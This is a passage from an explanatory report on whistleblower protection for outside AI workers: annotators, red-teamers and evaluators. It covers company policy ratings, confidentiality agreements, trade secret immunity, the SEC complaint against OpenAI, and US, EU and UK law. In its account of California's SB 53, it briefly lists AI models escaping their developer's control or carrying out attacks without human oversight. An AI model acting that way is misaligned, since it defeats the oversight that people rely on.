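The Future of Life Institute scored whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. It drew most of them from the EU's whistleblowing directive and from guidelines by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Chamber of Commerce, and added some on AI. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave no points where it found no information. These are the averages for the five developers in the comparison above:

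| Part of the policy | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and the people covered | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much. At least one score also looks wrong, because OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way communication although its policy describes it. Correcting that score would put OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead. xAI's score partly reflects secrecy, since an unpublished rule scores the same as no rule.

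For an outside worker, two of the 29 points matter more than the total. The first is the range of people the policy covers, on which Google and Meta scored 10, Anthropic 9, OpenAI 7 and xAI 0. The second is how easily those people can find the policy, on which OpenAI and Anthropic scored 10 and Google only 2. Google's policy may therefore protect many people who cannot access it. None of the 29 points covers whether a supplier may punish its own staff for using the developer's hotline, so OpenAI's ban on such punishment did not raise its score.

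The rating measures what companies promise, but the Future of Life Institute also looked at how they had behaved. It concluded that Meta had undermined reasonable written rules by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Under an emergency arbitration ruling, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, faces a fine of 50,000 dollars each time she breaches her agreement. An annotator could hardly afford to risk such a fine.

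A separate panel of seven experts graded the developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades matter to anyone considering a report because several channels accept reports that a developer has broken its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. A red-teamer would find it easier to report a breach of a numerical limit than of a promise to keep risk acceptable.

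AIWI rates only how open companies are about their whistleblowing systems. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its policy, including who may report, how investigations work and what protection people receive. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and surveys of staff trust. On AIWI's *AI Companies* page, OpenAI is the only one of six developers at Level 1, and none is at Level 2. The others are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI.

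OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 after a public row, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI attributes the row to the company's restrictive agreements with departing staff. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that AIWI considered incomplete, as the title of its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) shows. The Future of Life Institute treats Anthropic's policy as public and gives it full marks for accessibility. The two groups are judging different things. A worker who wants to report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy can find instructions, but one with a different complaint may not.

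No developer in either rating publishes figures on how its channel performs. Other industries do this more often. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Neither group rates data suppliers such as Appen, Sama or TELUS Digital, so their workers have no comparable scores for their employer's channel.

### Do workers know the channels and trust them?

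AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies, including contractors. A large share did not know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal reporting. If so, some people may avoid the training for fear of looking like potential whistleblowers.

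This is useful evidence of a problem but a poor measure of its size. AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews or separate results for contractors, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has an interest in the finding.

It is also uncertain whether reporting inside or outside the company is safer. AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But most people report to their own company first. About three-quarters of people who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had done so, according to its 2021 report. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if both routes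 were equally risky, so the 90 per cent figure cannot show which is safer.

Internal channels can also work. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies, which found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reporting may not be the cause, since well-run companies may attract more reports, but a high number of reports is not in itself a bad sign.

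Nobody appears to have asked annotators at suppliers the same questions on any scale. These annotators have more to learn than a developer's own staff, because they need to know their employer's reporting channel, the developer's channel, and which to use first.

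## What can a confidentiality agreement stop an outside worker from reporting?

A confidentiality agreement can usually stop an outside worker from giving a developer's secrets to a journalist, but it has much less force against a private report to a public authority about a suspected breach of the law. Outside workers have the least protection when the practice they want to report is dangerous but legal, which may often be the case in AI because few laws govern how developers train and test their models.

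### What do the agreements cover?

Annotators often accept confidentiality terms by clicking a button. Under the *Annotator Master Services Agreement* (2025) of Moonvalley, a Toronto AI company, "all information accessed through the platform constitutes Confidential Information". That includes project details, client information, annotation guidelines, other people's work and the data itself. Annotators also accept that the company's labelling requirements and quality measures are trade secrets, meaning business information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. They must keep all of this confidential for five years after the agreement ends.

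Under these terms, an annotator may discuss information that is already public and may talk to a lawyer in confidence. If a court orders them to disclose something, they must warn the company first. The confidentiality clause has no exception for voluntary reports to a public authority. The *Annotator Master Services Agreement* of Claru AI, a Californian company, has almost the same clause. Two contracts can't show what is usual across the industry. An exception may also appear elsewhere in a contract or in a linked policy, so workers should check both.

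People who label data through Label Studio, an annotation tool, accept a contractor agreement when they sign up and may have to sign another for a particular project, according to HumanSignal's *Confidentiality and NDA Obligations*. Red-teamers and evaluators see different information, so their agreements are more likely to cover unreleased models, test results and ways around a model's safeguards.

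### Who can enforce them?

A contract normally binds only the people and companies that agreed to it. Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), for example, is between Anthropic and a company that provides services to it. If one of that company's employees reveals a secret, Anthropic would normally have a contractual claim against the company, and the company would have one against the employee.

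| Agreement between | Who can normally enforce it | What the person who spoke out may face |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and supplier | The developer, against the supplier | Discipline by a supplier that fears losing its client |
| Supplier and its employee | The supplier | Dismissal, a court order or a claim for damages |
| Platform and self-employed annotator | The platform | A closed account, a court order or a claim for damages |
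| Developer and direct contractor or evaluator | The developer | Loss of the contract or of access to the model, a court order or a claim for damages |

A developer may be able to sue an annotator with whom it has no contract. The annotator's agreement with the supplier can give the developer a right to enforce it, and trade secret law applies without any contract.

Moonvalley's terms allow it to ask a court to stop a breach before it happens. For a year after an annotator's last project, the company can also ask for the business records it needs to check compliance with the confidentiality terms. Closing an annotator's account would be quicker and cheaper than going to court, so most annotators probably have more to fear from losing work than from a lawsuit.

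### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

The main US limit on these claims is an immunity that Congress created in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It appears among the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions. An individual who reveals a trade secret is not liable under federal or state trade secret law if:

- they reveal it in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer; and
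- their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in documents that someone files with a court under seal, which keeps them out of public view.

The immunity covers workers regardless of employment status, including freelance red-teamers and suppliers' annotators. They also don't have to report to the right agency, which helps people who report on AI because they often can't tell which authority is responsible. An earlier exception in the same chapter applied only if the government body had authority over the violation, but Congress dropped that condition in 2016.

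Any agreement on trade secrets or confidential information that an employer makes with an employee, individual contractor or consultant must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations. If it does neither, the agreement still stands, but the employer can't recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or its legal fees from the person it failed to notify.

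The immunity protects against trade secret claims but not, on its wording, against claims for breach of contract. A US court can refuse to enforce a contract that conflicts with public policy, but an annotator might not find out whether it would until a supplier had sued. The immunity also seems not to cover reports to officials outside the US, so it would not help an annotator in Nairobi who wrote to Kenya's data protection regulator. And it protects individuals, so an evaluation organisation or supplier that reports in its own name may have no immunity, even if an employee making the same report would.

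The most serious gap for AI safety is that the immunity applies only when the worker suspects a violation of law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies noted in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare.

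### The SEC rule and the complaint about OpenAI

A stronger rule applies to reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Rule 21F-17 (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*) bans anyone from impeding an individual from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible breach of securities law. The ban covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to enforce one, to prevent that contact.

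The rule covers suppliers and staffing agencies as well as developers, and it protects people who are not employees. In January 2024, for example, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over confidentiality terms it had imposed on its clients. The SEC can penalise a company for restrictive wording without evidence that the wording deterred anyone, according to The National Law Review.

In July 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements with employees. Their lawyers alleged that OpenAI had barred staff from contacting the SEC about breaches of securities law and made them give up any right to whistleblower awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.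 They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported.

OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. But some of its exit agreements required departing employees never to reveal the terms, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), so they couldn't openly discuss what the agreements forbade. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, at first risked losing equity worth about 1.7 million dollars if he criticised the company.

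Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities. In June 2025, Wilson and colleagues still described the SEC complaint as unresolved.

OpenAI has dropped the non-disparagement agreements that employees had felt pressured to sign to keep their equity. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the company stated that it did not prohibit reports to government agencies. Wilson and colleagues objected that OpenAI's statements did not clearly rule out punishing people who made such reports, and did not appear to cover Congress. OpenAI addressed both objections in the January 2026 version of the policy, which promises that people may report to outside authorities, including Congress, without notifying the company first, and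 that the company will not retaliate against them for doing so in good faith.

The policy also covers freelance red-teamers, whose written terms are now better than those of the employees who complained in 2024. But it doesn't change the agreement between a supplier and its annotators. OpenAI's Supplier Code of Conduct would have to do that.

The SEC rule also covers only a narrow subject. The whistleblowers tied AI safety to securities law by arguing that OpenAI had misled investors if it broke its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, by this logic, employees would have no protection at a company that developed dangerous models without making such commitments. An annotator would also have trouble knowing what the developer had told its investors.

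### The rules in California, the EU and the UK

**California's SB 53** bars developers from using contracts or internal policies to block the reports it protects. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the OnLabor blog, concludes that developers can't get around the law with broad confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements. But if an employee and a freelance red-teamer on the same safety team signed identical agreements, SB 53 would limit only the employee's agreement.

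Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person who makes a qualifying report does not breach a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed that the information was necessary to reveal the wrongdoing. This protection extends to trade secrets, and nobody can sign it away. It covers contractors and people who work for subcontractors and suppliers, but only if they report breaches of EU law in the areas that the Directive lists. The EU's AI Act adds breaches of that Act to the list, so it is easier to report an AI problem as a breach of law in the EU than in most of the United States.

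**UK law** makes a contract term void if it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure can be about a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. A UK worker could therefore be protected when reporting a dangerous but legal practice, where the US trade secret immunity would not apply. They would still have to meet the conditions for disclosing to the person or authority they told, and many self-employed people do not count as workers.

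### When the practice is dangerous but legal

Consider again the annotator whose team lead told her to mark borderline answers about toxic chemicals as harmless. Suppose she works in the United States on terms like Moonvalley's, and the instruction breaks no law.

| Whom she tells | Would this break her agreement? | Would the law or another rule protect her from enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Possibly, if her agreement is with a supplier | Perhaps, if the developer forbids suppliers to block reports |
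| A state attorney general | Yes, on its wording | Probably not, unless she suspects a violation of law |
| The SEC | Yes, on its wording | Only if she is reporting a possible breach of securities law |
| A lawyer | No, if she speaks in confidence | She doesn't need it |
| A journalist | Yes | Almost certainly not |

A lawyer is the safest person to tell first. Moonvalley's terms let her consult one even if she doesn't suspect that anyone has broken the law. The lawyer might find a legal problem she had missed. For example, if the developer has told customers that trained reviewers catch dangerous chemical advice, the instruction could make that claim deceptive. She would then have a suspected violation to report, and the trade secret immunity requires suspicion, not proof. Paying for the advice is difficult. Nonprofits can help, but an adviser who is not a lawyer would probably fall outside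 the exception in her agreement.

A worker probably takes less legal risk by telling the developer than by telling the attorney general. A supplier would find it hard to show that she harmed it by giving the developer information about the developer's own project, although it could claim that its staffing or quality checks were secret. If the developer is OpenAI, its supplier code supports her.

Reporting to the California attorney general is a more difficult case. OpenAI's policy says people can use the attorney general's hotline to report potentially catastrophic safety problems, and she could submit a report there. But OpenAI's permission would not by itself release her from a promise to her supplier, and SB 53 doesn't cover her.

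OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosures to the media as misconduct, and a supplier would probably do the same. The smart-glasses annotators relied on anonymity, which can make an agreement hard to enforce. It doesn't make the disclosure lawful, though, and a worker may still be identified if only a few people knew the information.

Many people won't work through these distinctions before deciding to stay silent. Wilson and colleagues quote a response to an anonymous survey from an AI company employee who believed that using government channels "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". The employee may have been wrong, depending on what they wanted to report, but an agreement can deter people even where it is unenforceable.

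### Personal data and dangerous technical detail

A report can harm other people if it contains the wrong material, so an annotator reporting intimate footage should not normally attach it. The file number, the date, the project nickname and a short description would help an investigator find the original, and an authority with the power to demand records can get it from the company. Images of child sexual abuse need particular care, because copying them can be a crime even when the person intends to report them.

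A red-teamer who has got a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon can report the model version, the date and the type of answer without including the prompt or the instructions. If the authority needs the full exchange, it can arrange a secure way to receive it.

Leaving out evidence makes a report easier to dismiss, but copying files creates legal risks. The US immunity does not excuse unlawful access to material, and OpenAI treats taking documents out of its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. Under EU law, however, people who make a qualifying report are not liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. A worker who is unsure can write down what they remember soon after the event and ask a lawyer before copying anything.

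### Evaluators who need permission to publish

A developer may insist on reading an outside evaluator's findings before the evaluator publishes them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. It said this was not true of the other reports on its website.

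A developer can have a good reason to review a report, since evaluators may have seen unreleased features or methods that attackers could copy. But if the developer can approve the whole report, rather than only remove confidential details, it can delay an embarrassing finding until after the model's release, or block it. A contract could prevent this by setting a short deadline for the review, limiting it to listed types of information, and letting evaluators say publicly that the developer removed something.

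These terms will matter more if evaluators work inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators would probably see far more confidential information than people who test a model briefly before release, so developers would have more reason to ask for a review. The public would learn little if developers could also veto what the evaluators published.

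A requirement for review before publication shouldn't apply to a confidential report to an authority, but a badly drafted clause could cover both by forbidding disclosure to any third party. Evaluators are in an especially weak legal position if their organisation has an unpaid partnership with the developer. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the proposed federal law of that name would not protect these evaluators, because it covers only current and former employees and independent contractors. They recommend protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

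Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to discourage protected reports, as the SEC rule does. The bill as they analysed it would stop a developer from enforcing an agreement after someone had made a protected report. That would help people who had already reported, but an evaluator deciding whether to report would still have a contract that appeared to forbid it.

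### Contractors that receive questions from Congress

Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on November 20, 2026, could affect outside workers on government AI projects. It requires federal contractors and subcontractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work or communications with the executive branch, according to The National Law Review (2026). They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A company that doesn't comply could lose its contract or its eligibility for future ones.

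The order applies to companies and does not mention their employees. Suppose a supplier provides raters for a developer's federal contract, and a congressional committee writes to ask how the raters check the model's answers. If the supplier is a subcontractor on that contract, it would have to notify the White House. A rater who contacted the committee on their own initiative would generally not need to tell the supplier or get its approval.

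Federal law protects contractors' and subcontractors' employees who tell Congress about certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. A confidentiality agreement can't waive these rights, and an executive order can't override the law. A separate clause in most federal contracts bans agreements that stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, but it doesn't mention Congress.

It is less clear what happens if a committee's staff contact a rater first. The order doesn't define a congressional request, so a cautious supplier might tell its staff to send any message from Congress to its lawyers. The National Law Review warns that such a policy could appear to restrict employees' own rights unless the company drafts it carefully. The White House's budget office has no deadline for issuing guidance, which leaves suppliers to work this out themselves when the new Congress meets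 in January 2027.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. An annotator may work for several platforms at once, so without confidentiality one developer's guidelines could reach another. Details of a model's weaknesses could help someone misuse it, and training data can contain other people's private information. OpenAI also cites US national security as a reason to bar staff from revealing trade secrets, though it makes an exception for protected disclosures.

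Wilson and colleagues reply that reporting to an authority is not the same as publishing. A regulator doesn't compete with the developer, and a worker may not need to reveal a trade secret. For instance, a safety test's method might be a trade secret even if its finding that the model is dangerous is not. They also found few whistleblowers who had harmed companies by revealing trade secrets. In the cases they found, the secrets were part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose blood tests did not work.

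This reply is convincing about reports to authorities, but Wilson and colleagues work for organisations that campaign for whistleblower protection or support whistleblowers, and a small number of known leaks could partly reflect how few people report. Officials can also leak information or store it badly. Those risks justify secure reporting systems and penalties for officials who misuse what they receive, but not a contract that stops an annotator from making the report. A developer could remove that obstacle by adding a sentence to its own agreements that allows confidential reports to authorities about serious dangers as well as suspected breaches of the law, and by requiring its suppliers to do the same.

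## Who is protected from retaliation under United States law?

Whistleblower laws in the United States usually protect a worker who loses a job or contract after making a report only if both the worker and the subject of the report are covered. Whether the worker is covered depends mostly on who employs or pays them. Covered subjects include fraud, breaches of law and sufficiently serious dangers. A freelance red-teamer who reports an obvious crime may have no claim because she isn't an employee, and a staff engineer may have none because the danger she reported was legal.

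No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only those made by government employees. Everyone else depends on state law and on federal statutes that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing or industries, such as nuclear power and aviation. These laws generally protect people who work in the United States, so they would offer little protection to an annotator in Nairobi.

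The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, including a supplier's employees, who act together over pay or working conditions, but it excludes independent contractors. It could cover a group of GlobalLogic raters, for example, but generally not self-employed annotators on a task platform with the same complaint.

### California protects employees

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers in every industry from retaliating against an employee who reports a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that someone broke the law, so an employee who is reasonably mistaken is still protected.

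SB 53 extends protection to reports of some dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition unclear. Theft of a model's weights can count as a critical safety incident, so the group could include everyone who works on information security, but a court could also limit the group to a few members of the safety team.

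These employees also have to judge whether the danger reaches SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
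- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would fall short of the threshold, and that a cyberattack directed by a human would not count, however much damage it caused. Harm spread over many separate incidents might not count either. Safety engineers can rarely predict a death toll that precisely, and those who guess wrong risk losing their jobs.

Any employee, whatever their role, can report that a developer has broken SB 53 itself, for example by hiding a critical safety incident, ignoring its own safety framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. An engineer who finds a false claim in a published safety report doesn't have to work out how many people the model might harm before reporting it.

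SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers above the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue threshold. More companies have probably passed both thresholds since then.

An employee who sues has some procedural advantages. California's SB 497 creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut it. A court can also order the employer to stop retaliating while the case continues. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat to a developer than the state's own penalty, which is at most 10,000 dollars per violation, compared with up to a million for other breaches of SB 53. For a developer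 with annual revenue of 500 million dollars, 10,000 dollars is 0.002 per cent of that revenue.

#### When a contractor may really be an employee

Neither law covers independent contractors, but a company cannot settle the question by calling someone a contractor. LawAI notes that people who work full-time for one developer on long contracts could argue that they are employees. California's general rule on employment status helps them. The Labor Code presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the company proves that:

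- the worker is free from its control;
- the work is outside the usual course of its business; and
- the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

A developer would struggle to show that testing its own models is outside its usual business, so a long-term red-teamer may have a fair argument that she is an employee. But the rule has many exceptions, including some for professional services and for contracts between businesses. A court would also have to decide that she is an employee before it considered whether the developer had punished her.

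In California, a supplier's employee can sue the supplier if it punishes her for reporting the developer. A state appeals court held in 2013, in *McVeigh v. Recology*, that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers reports of wrongdoing by third parties. Her case is harder if the developer ends the supplier's contract and the supplier then has no work for her.

In September 2026 California also created a register of AI auditors (AB 1405) and a system for certifying independent evaluators (SB 813), according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An auditor's staff could use section 1102.5 against a developer only if the developer were their employer, and the register does not make it their employer.

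### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers more people and more subjects. Since 2022 it has protected former employees, as well as individual independent contractors who carry out work for an employer's business and don't employ anyone themselves. A self-employed red-teamer who works alone would qualify, but one who has hired an assistant might not.

The law protects a person who reasonably believes that the employer's activity breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that this can include significant harm to a single person. The worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, there is imminent danger or a risk that the employer will destroy evidence. A freelancer who writes straight to the attorney general without a good reason could lose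 the protection.

The wording also creates a difficulty for people further down the supply chain, because the activity they report has to be their own employer's. Suppose a supplier's rater in New York reports that the developer has hidden a test result. The supplier could argue that the result had nothing to do with its own practices. It could hardly argue that if she had reported the supplier's instruction to mark dangerous answers as harmless.

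New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places duties on frontier developers but does not add a separate right against retaliation. It still helps whistleblowers, because a developer that failed to meet one of those duties would be breaking the law, and a worker could report that under section 740.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. According to the Future of Life Institute, its reporting channel matches California's, so it may not cover contractors. The state's general Whistleblower Act may be more useful to a supplier's employee. Since 2025 it has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it excludes genuine independent contractors.

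### Sarbanes-Oxley and *Lawson v. FMR*

The strongest precedent for protecting a supplier's staff comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a financial law that Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The Act protects people who report suspected fraud against shareholders, breaches of the SEC's rules, and certain other frauds. They can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor.

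For years it was unclear whether this protection covered anyone outside the listed company. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled on contractors in 2014, in *Lawson v. FMR*.

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees. Lawson had questioned accounting methods that she thought overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang had raised concerns about errors in a draft filing to the SEC. Both claimed that their employers had retaliated against them. The employers replied that the Act protected only the staff of public companies.

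The Court ruled for Lawson and Zang by six votes to three. The Act bars a public company, and any "contractor" or "subcontractor" of one, from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against "an employee". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that a contractor normally has power over its own staff, not its client's, so the ban makes most sense if it protects the contractor's staff. She also pointed to Enron, where outside accountants and lawyers were well placed to notice the fraud but had reason to fear losing work if they spoke up. If the Act excluded contractors' staff, almost nobody in the mutual fund industry would have protection.

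Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result based on the text alone and did not want to rely on what members of Congress had intended.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the section's headings, which mention employees of publicly traded companies, showed a narrower purpose. She also warned that, because the Act forbids retaliation by a public company's employees as well as its contractors, the majority's reading could lead to absurd results, such as a babysitter being able to sue a parent who worked for a listed supermarket chain. The majority replied that such cases had not appeared and suggested that the Act might apply only when a contractor is acting in its role for the public company. It left the exact limit to later cases, and some lower courts have since required that the fraud concern the public company itself.

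Under the ruling, GlobalLogic could not lawfully punish a rater for reporting that Google had misled shareholders about how it checks its models, because GlobalLogic is a contractor and Google's parent, Alphabet, is a listed company. The Act would not protect a rater who reported only that a chatbot gave dangerous answers, because a dangerous product is not necessarily a fraud. It also offers little protection to staff at a privately held developer's suppliers. The ruling concerned contractors' employees, so a self-employed red-teamer would have a much weaker claim.

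### Workers on federal contracts

Two statutes protect people who work for companies with federal contracts. 41 U.S.C. 4712 applies to contracts with most civilian agencies, and 10 U.S.C. 4701 applies to contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. Contracts with intelligence agencies have their own rules. Both statutes cover employees of subcontractors, so an annotator at a supplier can qualify as a covered employee if the supplier is part of the contract.

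They also cover more subjects than Sarbanes-Oxley. A worker can report what she reasonably believes to be gross waste or mismanagement of federal money, abuse of authority over a contract, a breach of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They are probably the best protection federal law now offers a supplier's employee who reports a dangerous but legal practice.

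The annotator whose team lead told her to mark borderline answers about toxic chemicals as harmless may have been rating a model that the developer was building under a federal contract. If so, and if her employer was a subcontractor, she could report the instruction to the agency's inspector general or a member of Congress. If her employer dismissed her for this, she could complain to the inspector general, who investigates and reports to the head of the agency. The agency can order the company to give her back her job and lost pay. If the agency refuses, or has not acted after 210 days, she can go to court.

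An annotator's main difficulty would be finding out that she was protected, because if she doesn't know the client's name, she is unlikely to know which government contract pays for her task.

The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would strengthen these protections. Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate for unanimous consent to take it up, according to the Congressional Record. Until both chambers pass it and it becomes law, contractors' staff have to rely on the two existing statutes.

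### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate in May 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025).

Because the bill's "covered individual" can be a contractor as well as an employee, a self-employed red-teamer would have the same right as a staff engineer, without first having to argue about her status. She could report:

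- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a breach of federal law connected with AI; or
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It protects a worker whose report turns out to be wrong if she reasonably believed it. She can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act.

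Gitau and colleagues argue that the phrase about a failure to respond would require a worker to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and would let a company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The standard of reasonable belief makes this less severe, since the worker would only need good reason to think the response was inadequate. But the phrase would still be hard on outside workers, because an annotator rarely learns what the developer did with her warning, while an engineer may attend the meeting at which managers dismiss one.

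They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws. Under the bill as drafted, an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53 would have no federal protection unless she could also point to a breach of federal law or a danger that met the bill's test.

#### How a worker would bring a claim

A worker would start with a complaint to the Labor Department. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation against her, which is easier than showing it was the main reason. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

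Under the bill, a worker must first complain to the Labor Department, following the procedure of the aviation whistleblower statute, which allows 90 days. The six-year limit described in the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the later court case. A worker who waited a year to complain because she was relying on the six-year limit would probably have lost her claim.

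If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. These remedies suit employees better than freelancers. A red-teamer whose contract wasn't renewed has no job to return to and may struggle to show what she would have earned. No contract or arbitration clause could remove the right to sue, which should help platform workers, who often have to accept standard terms before they see any tasks.

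Gitau and colleagues propose several ways to strengthen the bill's remedies. One is to copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation, which could help an annotator whose task queue emptied a week after she complained. Another is to let a court intervene before the case ends. They also suggest protecting people whose visas depend on their employer and fining companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue, since the bill has no penalty beyond what the company pays the worker.

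### Would evaluators fall outside the bill?

Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis in July 2026 for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. Their main objection to who the bill covers is that it leaves out researchers who test a model under an unpaid partnership between their organisation and the developer. Such a researcher is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, but she could discover, for example, that the developer had designed a test in a way that would understate what the model can do.

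The bill's definition of an employer includes companies, contractors, subcontractors, agents and individuals, so it is broad enough to cover an evaluation organisation, a supplier or a staffing agency. But an employer must also pay a covered individual for providing work to it. An evaluation organisation pays its researcher, so it could not punish her for going to Congress, but the developer does not pay her and so would not count as her employer.

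A lawyer could still argue for a wider reading. The bill forbids an employer to blacklist, harass or discriminate against "a covered individual", directly or indirectly, and doesn't specify that the individual must be its own employee. On this reading, the developer is an employer because it has its own staff, and the researcher is a covered individual because she is someone's employee. The developer would therefore break the law if it pressed the evaluation organisation to remove her. The Supreme Court gave a similarly broad meaning to "an employee" in *Lawson*.

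Other parts of the bill make that reading hard to defend. The ban concerns the terms and conditions of the individual's work, and a report inside a company counts only if it goes to someone at "the employer of the covered individual". A researcher who took her concern to the developer's safety team would therefore not be clearly protected, though she would be if she wrote to a member of Congress. A supplier's annotator who used the developer's hotline, as OpenAI's code encourages, would have the same problem because the developer is not her employer.

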